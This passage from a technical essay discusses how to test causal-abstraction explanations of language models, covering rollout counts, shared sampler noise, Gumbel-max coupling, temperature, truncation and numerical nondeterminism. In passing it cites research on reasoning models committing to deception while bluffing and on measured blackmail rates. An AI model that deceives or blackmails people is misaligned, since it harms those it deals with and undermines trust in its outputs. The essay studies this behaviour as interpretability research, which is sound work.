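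This makes long texts manageable, but a high-level model can then easily pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose a network adds 6 and 8 by counting up from 6, while the high-level model adds 4 to 6 and then adds another 4. Both always answer 14, so the divergence between their answers is zero, but the divergence between their traces is infinite because the high-level model never counts. If τ keeps only the answer, the test can't detect the mistake. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes a similar criticism of interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs.

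A useful τ must therefore keep the intermediate steps that the explanation is about. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) suggests summarising a trace by recording how the distribution over possible answers changes from step to step. This shows when the model settles on an answer but not what caused the changes, so an explanation still needs a high-level model that predicts them.

Labelling errors, like discarding information, can make a poor explanation look better than it is. Suppose 80 per cent of the network's traces contain a plan and the high-level model predicts 50 per cent, a total variation distance of 0.3. If the labeller mislabels one trace in five at random, the measured rates are 68 and 50 per cent, and the distance shrinks to 0.18.

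Some influences never appear in the text. Im and colleagues added text to moral dilemmas suggesting that the author was in the wrong. This lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but they found an explicit mention of the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses. Much of its influence passed through activations at the question and at filler tokens such as line breaks. A τ defined only on the words of the trace would miss this route.

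### How many rollouts a claim needs

The standard error of a rate p estimated from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 rollouts and a rate near 50 per cent, this is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so an effect has to reach roughly 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take 5,000 rollouts in each condition.

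Rare outcomes also make KL divergence hard to estimate. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 37 per cent of samples of 100, and the estimate can then be infinite unless the researcher smooths the counts.

Even 100 rollouts per sentence require a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens if each covers half the trace on average. Testing every sentence at the usual 5 per cent level would also produce about seven false alarms per trace.

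Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used resampling on a much larger scale to find where reasoning models commit to deception, for example when bluffing in a card game. They generated 94.1 million continuations, 50 at each tested point, and counted a change of more than 30 percentage points in the deception rate (about three standard errors) as a commitment. To save rollouts, they first searched for the part of the trace where the rate changed most, then tested more points there. Between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained such a change. The gradual effect of the hints in *Thought Branches* is therefore not a general rule.

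Du and colleagues look for lasting shifts in the probability of the final answer, which guards against isolated random spikes. They also replace KL divergence with the signed change in this probability, because KL doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards or away from its answer. In one trace, two sentences that proposed checking for an error looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. In the main test set for a small Qwen model, only 1.8 per cent of steps had a clear effect.

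Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, disputes what such jumps mean when researchers limit the length of each continuation. The success rate can rise simply because the remaining work now fits within the limit. Bulut compared continuing a trace with starting again on the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs contained a partial trace that a restart couldn't match under the study's rules. The basic test used four continuations per point. A true success rate of 50 per cent would give at least three successes 31 per cent of the time, so Bulut added attempts in doubtful cases. The objection matters less for Macar and colleagues, who ask which decision a model makes rather than whether it finishes a calculation.

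Neighbouring points in a trace usually have similar outcome distributions, so pooling their results can reduce the number of rollouts needed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, then pooled results from neighbouring points between sharp changes. When they sampled at every fourth token, 30 rollouts per point with pooling were as accurate as about 100 without it. But at the largest jumps, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

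One can also spread the rollouts over many traces. In a study of how a language model judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. This design suits causal abstraction well because its results describe a kind of sentence across many runs, as a high-level variable must.

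Some methods use less compute by avoiding rollouts, but they answer narrower questions. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a causal model of the parts of one trace and estimate each part's effect on the probability of the later text. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of parts, but the results describe only that trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses forced answers at temperature 0 to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. A forced answer is the one the model would give if interrupted, which may differ from the one it would reach by continuing.

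## Must an explanation match every draw or only the distribution?

Replaying a run's noise and drawing fresh rollouts suggest two standards for an explanation. The stricter standard requires the high-level model to give the same outcome as the network whenever both receive the same noise, with or without an intervention. The looser one requires only that it give each outcome the right probability after each intervention. The looser standard is the usual one, and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes the whole theory as requiring "interventional consistency" between models. Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation and Lorenz and Tull's counterfactual abstraction are stricter.

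### Two coins with the same probabilities

Matching every draw guarantees matching distributions. Suppose that, under a given intervention, the network's token translates into the high-level model's outcome for every value of the noise. Then the same noise values produce heads in both models, so heads has the same probability in both. If the match fails in 2 per cent of runs, the two probabilities of any event can differ by at most 2 percentage points. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* similarly requires that the results of a method for generating counterfactuals, averaged over individual runs, reproduce the interventional distribution.

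Two causal models can give the same distribution without matching on every draw, even for a fair coin. Suppose a language model answers "Heads" or "Tails" to either of two prompts, depending on a noise bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one causal model, the bit determines the token in the same way under both prompts. In the other, the second prompt reverses the rule.

| Noise bit | First prompt, both models | Second prompt, no reversal | Second prompt, reversal |
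|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Heads" | "Heads" | "Tails" |
| 1 | "Tails" | "Tails" | "Heads" |

This is the earlier coin machine with a prompt in place of the switch. Each token has probability 1/2 under either prompt in both models, so fresh runs cannot distinguish the models. If the first prompt produced "Heads", the probability that the second prompt would also have produced "Heads" is 1 in the model without the reversal and 0 in the model with it. The probability is 1/2 under Beckers's rule, which gives every changed prompt a fresh draw.

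The gap widens with the number of outcomes. Beckers describes a variable with 1,000 values that are equally likely whatever value its cause takes. If the cause changes, counterfactual stability requires the variable to keep the same value, while a fresh draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it.

### How little the probabilities determine

A second example from Beckers has unequal probabilities. Let X be 1 if a prompt contains a certain sentence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is yes. Suppose that yes has probability 0.3 with the sentence and 0.6 without it. A deterministic model needs a noise variable that selects one of four ways for Y to respond to X, and the probabilities of the four can differ a great deal:

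| Response of Y to X | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0.3 | 0 |
| Y is the reverse of X | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Y is always 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Y is always 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both models give the right probability of yes for each prompt. Suppose the prompt contained the sentence and the answer was yes. In model A, only copying could have produced this answer, so without the sentence the answer would certainly have been no. In model B, only "always 1" could have produced it, so without the sentence the answer would certainly still have been yes.

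Beckers concludes that the probabilities of counterfactuals are "entirely unbounded". That is true for these numbers but not in general, because a model like A exists only if the two probabilities of yes add up to 1 or less. If the probability of yes were 0.6 with the sentence and 0.8 without it, the probability of no without it would be 0.2. So when the answer with the sentence was yes, the chance that it would have been no without the sentence could be at most 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

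Beckers's rule gives 0.4 in the original example, the ordinary probability of "no" without the sentence. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* proves that a rule by Galhotra and Halpern gives the same answer. But the older and newer versions of Beckers's rule can differ on questions that combine several counterfactuals. Suppose that X and Y were both 0, and consider the contradictory pair "with X = 1, Y would have been 1" and "with X = 1, Y would have been 0". The older version makes a separate draw for each statement and gives the pair a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the newer version gives it a probability of zero.

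Someone who knows the sampler can tell whether model A or model B is right. Removing the sentence makes yes more likely, and with only two outcomes, a draw that gave yes before still gives yes under both inverse transform sampling and Gumbel-max sampling. Model B is therefore right for either sampler, though nobody could learn this from the probabilities alone.

### The smallest possible disagreement

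The coupling lemma connects the two standards. By this lemma, as Lorberbom and colleagues note, the total variation distance between two distributions p and q is the smallest disagreement rate any coupling of them can achieve. The probability that both draws are token i is at most min(p_i, q_i), and these minimums sum to 1 minus the total variation distance. A sampler reaches this limit by drawing token i from p and keeping it with probability min(1, q_i/p_i). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that q favours more than p does, in proportion to the excess.

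Equal distributions have distance zero, so some shared noise makes the two models agree in every run. However, the lemma covers only one intervention at a time. We can pair the two coin models' noise bits so that the models always agree under one prompt, but agreement under the other prompt requires the opposite pairing.

The lemma also doesn't imply that the deployed sampler achieves the best coupling. In the colour example, suppose two programs use inverse transform sampling with the same random number, but one lists "blue" first and the other lists "green" first. They choose the same token only when the number lies between 0.335 and 0.665, which happens in 33 per cent of runs. Independent draws would agree in 51 per cent of runs.

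### How well Gumbel-max sampling does

The best coupling requires knowledge of both distributions, but a sampler has to pick its token without knowing what anyone will later compare it with. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, study this as a game in which Alice and Bob hold one distribution each, share random numbers and cannot communicate. They prove that if both use Gumbel-max sampling, then

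probability of the same token ≥ (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance. The best coupling achieves 1 − TV. In their numerical case, Alice's probabilities for three tokens are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and Bob's are 1/3 each, so the distance is 1/3. The figures for independent draws and inverse transform sampling follow from the same probabilities.

| Method | Probability of the same token |
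|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1/3 |
| Inverse transform sampling, tokens in the order given | 1/2 |
| Guaranteed minimum for Gumbel-max | 1/2 |
| Weighted MinHash, an older method | 7/12 |
| Gumbel-max | 2/3 |
| Best coupling | 2/3 |

Gumbel-max sampling achieves the highest possible agreement rate here. In the earlier case where an intervention made the three colours equally likely, its agreement rate of 0.635 was slightly below that of the best coupling but well above the minimum of 0.50.

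No sampler can guarantee more than this minimum for every pair of distributions. Suppose one prompt makes "blue" and "purple" equally likely, another "purple" and "green", and a third "blue" and "green". The distance between any two of these distributions is 1/2, so a coupling built for one pair of prompts could make their tokens agree half the time. But for any fixed noise, each prompt yields one colour, and no colour is possible under all three prompts, so at most one of the three pairs can agree. The average agreement across the pairs is therefore at most 1/3, which is the minimum for a distance of 1/2, and Gumbel-max reaches it.

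*Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025), which uses the same bound to speed up image generation, calls it "almost tight" to the best coupling. That description is fair for similar distributions. At a distance of 0.1, the minimum is 0.82 and the best coupling achieves 0.90. At a distance of 0.5, the minimum is a third lower than what the best coupling achieves. On next-token distributions from language models, Daliri and colleagues found that Gumbel-max often came close to the best coupling.

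A high-level model that gives a probability to every token can therefore match most draws by matching the distribution, if it uses the network's own Gumbel noise. If the distance between its distribution and the network's never exceeds 0.001 at any step, it will reproduce a whole 500-token text with probability at least 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the best coupling. For such a model the two standards are nearly the same. They differ when the high-level model has variables of its own, such as a coin or a plan, because the probabilities don't show how the noise determines those variables.

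### The case for matching draws

People often want an explanation of a single output. Suppose a customer service model insults a user, and somebody suspects that an odd sentence in its instructions was the cause. New samples can't show what this answer would have been without the sentence, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress. But if the operator has stored the random numbers, replaying them without the sentence may show that this answer would have been polite, even if 1 per cent of answers are insulting with or without the sentence.

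Both findings can be true. The operator can learn from the replay what this insult depended on, but deleting the sentence wouldn't reduce the number of insults, because other runs would become insulting instead. An operator who wants fewer insults needs to know the rate.

Shared noise also reduces the number of runs needed to compare two models, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed for pairs of language models, and the same reduction is available when testing an explanation. Suppose the network says yes with probability 0.60 and the high-level model with probability 0.62. With separate noise, each needs about 4,800 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the two disagree in 2 per cent of runs, so 150 paired runs have a 95 per cent chance of containing a disagreement. One disagreement is enough to show that the distributions differ,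 since equal distributions would always produce the same answer under the same sampler and noise.

But this is a test of distributions, so someone who cares only about distributions can use it too. Lorberbom and colleagues take this view when they choose a sampler because its estimates have low variance. Lower variance is a reason to share noise during testing, but it doesn't show that an explanation has to predict every draw.

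A more philosophical question is whether the noise is real. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers tries to settle a long dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl assumes that hidden variables determine every outcome. Dawid replies that in many cases no such variables exist, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers sides with Pearl wherever the hidden variables have a realistic interpretation. A random number in a computer's memory surely has one.

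Beckers also requires a causal model to be complete, meaning that its exogenous variables leave out no further cause of any outcome. A model of a particular computer that omits the random number fails this requirement. His idealised reading avoids the problem by taking the language model as the system to explain, but an engineer with a log file usually wants to explain the computer.

### The case for matching distributions

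The main argument for matching only the distribution is that a draw-level explanation depends on details unrelated to the network. If an engineer reverses the order in which the sampler lists the tokens, the probabilities stay the same and users notice nothing. Yet in the colour example, an explanation that had predicted every token correctly would then be wrong in two thirds of runs. A theory of what the network has learned shouldn't need revision because of a change to the sampler.

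Access also matters, because users of commercial services can rerun a prompt but usually can't see the sampler's noise. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment can distinguish between mechanisms with the same interventional distributions. For a language model, this limit applies only to outsiders, because the operator can read the sampler's code.

A related objection is that past draws are poor guides to future ones. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* warns that someone who made policy with Beckers's counterfactuals would approve of using a coin toss to decide relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. His rule keeps the result of a toss that has already happened, so if that toss went well, the rule implies that tossing would go well, even though the next toss may not. The warning applies even more strongly to shared noise, which also fixes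 the draws that come after a change.

An explanation could also match draws for some variables and distributions for others. *CasualSynth* (2026), a system for generating synthetic data, first draws the values of a few variables from a causal model and then writes a document to fit them. To produce a counterfactual, it reuses the stored noise for the variables but samples the new document independently, so only the variables are meant to be consistent with the original draw. This seems the right level of detail for most explanations of long texts. It is harder with an ordinary language model, because the noise is attached to individual tokens and a high-level value such as "contains a plan" may depend on hundreds of draws.

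### What resampling assumes

Researchers who resample reasoning traces, such as Macar and colleagues, keep the text before a chosen sentence and redraw the text after it. The same procedure seems to follow from the general definition in Beckers's semantics, although he applies that definition to language models only for changes to the prompt.

Suppose a researcher replaces one token in the middle of a text. Under Beckers's rule, every earlier token keeps its value because its direct causes haven't changed. Every later token gets a fresh draw given the new text, because the replaced token is one of its direct causes. Shared noise would also preserve the earlier tokens, since their inputs and noise don't change, so the two approaches disagree only about the text after the replaced token.

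The fit is worse for the comparisons that researchers build on resampling. To measure a sentence's importance, they also generate rollouts with the original sentence left in place. Under Beckers's rule, every one of these rollouts would repeat the original trace, because nothing has changed. The rollouts are new samples from a given starting point rather than counterfactual versions of the run.

The same problem arises when the model writes a new sentence from the same starting point. The rule would restore the old sentence because nobody has set anything from outside. The rule supports this procedure only if we treat each new sentence as an insertion and average over the insertions. Importance scores are therefore best understood as effects on the distribution of new runs, even when the starting point comes from a logged run.

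### An experiment that could separate the standards

Experiments could partly settle whether requiring an explanation to match every draw adds anything in practice. A test needs two high-level models that predict the same distributions but different draws under recorded noise.

A coin toss with coded answers would work as an example. One prompt asks the language model to toss a coin and reply only with A for heads or B for tails, and the other swaps the letters. Both high-level models have two variables, the code and the face of the coin. In the face-first model, the noise determines the face as directly as the probabilities allow. In the letter-first model, the noise determines the letter, so swapping the code usually reverses the face.

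Suppose the network answers A with probability 0.55 under the original code and 0.60 under the swapped one. The probability of heads is then 0.55 under the original code and 0.40 under the swapped one, and both high-level models can reproduce these figures exactly. The researcher records the noise from 100 runs with the original code and reruns each with the same noise and the swapped code. The face-first model predicts a different face in about 15 runs, the fewest that the coupling lemma allows. The letter-first model predicts a different letter in about 5 runs, and therefore a different face in about 95.

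If the answer is a single token, the letter-first model must win, because the network makes no random choice before the sampler receives the probabilities of the letters. The result is harder to predict if the language model is allowed to reason before it answers. If it first writes that the coin landed heads and then looks up the letter, the noise determines the face, and the face-first model should win. A fixed format for the reasoning would help keep the random choice at the same step in both runs.

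The researcher needs to check that replaying the original prompt reproduces the original text exactly, which requires control over the batch, and to repeat the test with a different sampler. If the same high-level model comes out best with each sampler, the draws reveal something about how the language model reaches its answer. If the best model changes with the sampler, the extra detail describes the sampler, and an explanation that matches only the distributions omits nothing about the network.

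No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. The replays by Ravfogel and colleagues compare a network with an altered version of itself and involve no high-level model. The closest work may be *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), which uses verified facts about exogenous variables to eliminate candidate causal models. A recorded random number is such a fact, whereas Gumbel-max methods infer the likely values of unknown noise.

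If the face-first model won, supporters of the looser standard could respond by adding a variable for the text the language model writes before its answer. A researcher could then change "heads" to "tails" in that text and see whether the letter changes, which requires only fresh runs. Some differences between draws would become differences between distributions in this more detailed model. This isn't possible in the single-token version, because there is no earlier text to change.

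## Must an explanation hold at every temperature?

An explanation that matches a language model at one temperature may fail at another, whether it has to match every draw or only the distribution. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 changes the probability of nearly every token but leaves the network unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether a failure at the new temperature counts against an explanation that worked at the old one.

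### Two ways to write temperature

Temperature is a setting rather than a source of randomness. The user or developer chooses it once, while the sampler draws new noise for every token. In Gumbel-max sampling, the token is the one with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i. Multiplying all these sums by the positive number T doesn't change which is largest, so

argmax over i of ( z_i / T + g_i ) = argmax over i of ( z_i + T · g_i )

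One can therefore either divide the logits by T or multiply the noise by T. In the colour example, "blue", "purple" and "green" had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of 0.37, 1.03 and −0.48, and "blue" won at T = 1. At T = 2, dividing the logits gives sums of 1.37, 1.53 and −0.48, while multiplying the noise gives 2.73, 3.06 and −0.95. "Purple" wins either way, and with this noise the answer changes from "blue" to "purple" at a temperature of about 1.5.

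The two forms put temperature in different parts of the causal model. If T divides the logits, changing T changes the token's mechanism. If T multiplies the noise, the mechanism stays the same, but the distribution of the exogenous noise widens as T rises.

With inverse transform sampling, temperature has to go into the mechanism rather than the distribution of the random number r. Three equally likely tokens each have probability 1/3 at every temperature, so r would have to fall below 1/3 in a third of draws. But if there are only two tokens, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, raising T from 1 to 2 raises the first probability to 0.41. If the mechanism stayed the same, r would have to fall below 1/3 in 41 per cent of draws. No single distribution for r can meet both requirements.

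### What exact and uniform transformations guarantee

With Gumbel noise, a uniform transformation has to hold at every temperature, because it must hold for every noise distribution and changing the temperature only changes that distribution. An exact transformation has to hold for only one distribution, so it may hold at only one temperature. For example, if a network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 at T = 1, a high-level coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is an exact transformation at T = 1 and at no other temperature.

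The uniform condition allows the high-level coin to have a different bias at each temperature. It guarantees that a matching bias exists but gives no way to find it. Suppose that at T = 1 a network answers "Yes" with probability 0.4 and "No", "no" and "Nope" with probability 0.2 each, and τ maps the last three to no. The probability of yes rises to 0.57 at T = 0.5 and approaches 1 as T approaches 0, because "Yes" is the most probable single token. Applying the temperature formula to the high-level probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 would instead give yes a probability of 0.31 at T = 0.5 and make no certain in the limit. Temperature acts on tokens, so its effect on an answer depends on how many tokens share that answer and how probable each one is.

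### A nearly fair coin

A high-level model with a fixed distribution can be badly wrong at other temperatures even if it is almost right at T = 1. Suppose the high-level model is a fair coin and the network has a 51/49 split between "Heads" and "Tails" at T = 1. The network's probability of "Heads" at temperature T is then 1 / (1 + (49/51)^(1/T)), which approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

| Temperature | Probability of "Heads" | Total variation distance from a fair coin |
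|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 0.5 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the network's distance from a fair coin approaches 0.5, the value Simmons measured when the sampler always took the top token. Down to about T = 0.1, the distance is close to 0.01/T. A researcher who accepts a distance of up to 0.05 can therefore call the network a fair coin at any temperature above 0.2.

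Low temperatures magnify small errors because sampling divides every difference between logits by the temperature. If the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 at T = 1 and a high-level model gives it 0.49, the gap is 0.02. It grows to 0.20 at T = 0.1 and to 1 as T approaches 0. Scoring an explanation only on the top token tests it in that limit. Only a high-level model that gets every token's probability exactly right at one temperature will be right at all of them, assuming it uses the same formula for temperature as the network.

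### Where temperature belongs

One response is to make temperature a variable in both models. Beckers remarks that the user's settings could easily become variables in the causal model of a language model. The high-level coin would then need a temperature and a rule for how temperature changes its bias, and ω would pair "set the temperature to 0.1" in one model with the same setting in the other. This makes the explanation easier to test, since a researcher can fit it at T = 1 and check its predictions at T = 0.3. But a real coin has no sampling temperature, so an observer who wants to know whether a language model simulates a coin would do better to state the temperature at which the explanation holds than to add temperature to the coin.

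Beckers mostly leaves the settings implicit and treats each combination of them as "effectively" a different language model. On this view, the blackmail rates that Macar and colleagues measured at temperature 0.7 describe the model at 0.7, and an explanation of them need not hold for the same network at temperature 1. That is a sensible rule for reporting results, but it hides the fact that the two models share every weight and compute the same activations on any given text.

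The two treatments also differ on counterfactual questions. If temperature is a variable, lowering it from 1 to 0.99 is like any other slight change to the distribution. Beckers's rule redraws every token, while replaying the Gumbel noise usually keeps each original token. If each temperature defines a separate model, the question of what this run would have produced at 0.99 is about a different model.

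Researchers who explain only the computation up to the logits can argue that temperature is irrelevant, because the network computes the logits before temperature is applied. For a fixed text, this is correct, since one forward pass gives the logits needed to calculate the probabilities at every temperature. An interchange intervention on a stored text also inserts the same activations at any temperature.

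Temperature affects which texts the network goes on to read. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far next-token distributions are from uniform, using the logits before any sampling. Temperature hardly changed the result in transformers, the usual architecture for language models, but changed it strongly in state space models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward from step to step. Temperature can't alter the logits for a given text, so the effect presumably came from differences in the texts the models had produced.

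Logits are the right object for a claim about one forward pass, but not for a claim about how often a language model will form a plan or make a threat. Those frequencies depend on temperature, which users change, so an explanation of them should either include temperature or state the range of temperatures in which it applies. Testing that range takes a lot of compute for long texts, because each new temperature needs its own rollouts.

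### Learning an abstraction that survives changes in the noise

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* requires an abstraction to hold for a set of noise distributions that the researcher chooses, rather than for just one or for all of them. A natural choice would be the distributions produced by a range of temperatures, say from 0.2 to 1.2.

The formal definition must change before it can serve this purpose, because it requires every low-level distribution on one list to match every high-level distribution on the other. If the network's coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time at one temperature and 60 per cent at another, no single high-level distribution can match both. Each temperature would need its own high-level distribution, as in a uniform transformation.

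The paper's learning method, DiRoCA, learns a τ that multiplies the low-level variables by a matrix. It estimates the noise from data, then alternates between two steps. One step shifts the noise samples, within a fixed radius, to make the abstraction error as large as possible. The other adjusts the matrix to reduce that error. The radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, which here is the root-mean-square distance the noise values must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of zero, the method uses only the estimated noise.

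The researchers tested it on simulated systems, including a model of lung cancer diagnosis with six variables reduced to three, and on battery manufacturing data and coloured images of digits. They added random noise to the test data and compared the errors. In the linear simulations, the version with zero radius did slightly better on clean data, but its error grew much faster as the noise increased. The table shows the errors when all the test data were noisy. "Best radius" is the radius that performed best in each setting, while the other radius came from a formula.

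| Method | Battery data | Digit images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero radius | 320 ± 148 | 22,201 ± 1,493 |
| Radius from the formula | 297 ± 168 | 215 ± 9 |
| Best radius | 268 ± 142 | 48 ± 1 |

The improvement is very large on the images but small compared with the spread on the battery data. The choice of radius also matters, because a bad choice can produce a larger error than a radius of zero. In a linear version of the lung cancer model, the researchers deliberately paired some interventions wrongly in ω. The error was 306 with zero radius, 304 with the best radius and 459 with the radius from the formula.

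DiRoCA assumes additive noise, meaning that each variable equals a function of its direct causes plus its own independent noise. A language model's scores fit this assumption, because each score z_i + T · g_i is a function of the text plus noise. The drawn token fits less well, because it is a category, not a number plus noise. One could treat the token as a variable with no noise of its own, but the method also needs to recover the noise by subtraction, and a finished text shows only which score was largest. A matrix is also a poor way to translate text into a value such as "contains a plan". The method therefore doesn't cover ordinary language models as it stands.

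A Wasserstein radius would be a bad way to describe a change in temperature. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the Gumbel noise by a distance of about 200, even after subtracting its average. A radius that large also allows adding 200 to the noise of one token in every run. The sampler would then choose that token almost regardless of the text, and no useful abstraction could hold under that change. Varying only the temperature would test the change users actually make.

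### Removing tokens altogether

Truncation gives some tokens zero probability, which temperature does only at T = 0. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Rescaling the noise can't reproduce truncation, because Gumbel noise of any width gives every token some chance. Noise that depended on the prompt could imitate truncation for that prompt, but if a researcher then changed an activation, the permitted tokens might change while the noise stayed the same. Truncation therefore belongs in the mechanism, and an abstraction that holds at every temperature may still fail under top-k sampling.

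If a high-level model matches the untruncated distribution and truncation discards a total probability of m, the total variation distance between the model and the network is m, and the KL divergence from the network to the model is −ln(1 − m). Keeping only "blue" and "purple" in the colour example discards 0.09, which gives a distance of 0.09 and a divergence of 0.094 nats. The divergence from the model to the network is infinite, because the model sometimes produces "green" and the network never does.

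Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature because temperature doesn't change their order, but top-p may keep different ones. Suppose a program applies temperature before top-p, with p = 0.9. At T = 1, "blue" and "purple" have a combined probability of 0.91, so the program discards "green". Just above T = 1.07, the combined probability of "blue" and "purple" falls below 0.9, and the probability of "green" jumps from 0 to 0.1. A high-level model that assumes probabilities change smoothly with temperature will miss such jumps.

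Truncation can also make an abstraction exact, which the two-headed coin requires. If a network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.95, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 will never produce "Tails".

### Variation at temperature zero

Rounding and batching can change a language model's answer even at temperature 0. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens in four language models, each run at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. It compares BF16, a common 16-bit number format that rounds heavily, with the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

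A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered a set of 500 mathematics problems under different configurations. In BF16, more than 90 per cent of its answers diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. On 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across configurations was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

These changes begin where two tokens nearly tie. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The gap between the two logits had changed by 0.125, which is one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) considers training that widens the gap between the top tokens to prevent such changes. This might make the answers more stable,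 but it would also change the network that the explanation is about.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this variation as a temperature. They asked GPT-4.1-nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature 0 and recorded how often it repeated its most common answer. They then found the temperature at which each of two small reference models, run on a stable local system, varied by a similar amount. These temperatures were 0.05 and 0.10, an average of 0.075. With only 30 questions, the averages were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

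If a background temperature of 0.075 worked like an ordinary one, the 51/49 coin would land tails in 37 per cent of runs at a nominal temperature of 0, whereas the deterministic theory predicts no tails. However, the 37 per cent figure depends heavily on the reference model. Also, unlike Gumbel noise, rounding gives the same result every time if the batch and the hardware are the same, so repeated runs aren't independent draws.

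Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that small differences in token probabilities can significantly affect sampled text, though less so when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged accuracy over four runs on the 500 problems. The standard deviation of this average across configurations was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16, and lower in FP32 for all four models.

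The list of exogenous variables must therefore include more than the prompt, the sampler's noise and the batch. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as deterministic only when the weights, the text, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment (the number format, hardware and batch) are all fixed. For systems that call tools or search the web, they add the retrieved documents and the tools' responses, which can differ between runs of the same request.

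Unlike the sampler's noise, the numerical environment acts inside the forward pass, so it can change activations as well as tokens. An interchange intervention that fails by a 0.05 gap between two logits in BF16 may have failed only because of rounding, so a researcher should repeat it in FP32 before rejecting the high-level model.

The batch and hardware can also be a common cause of many tokens in the same run, like the single random number that the faulty sampler used for two words. Observed frequencies then no longer determine what happens when a researcher inserts a token. Researchers can solve this problem by fixing the batch and hardware, or by recording them and comparing only runs that share them.
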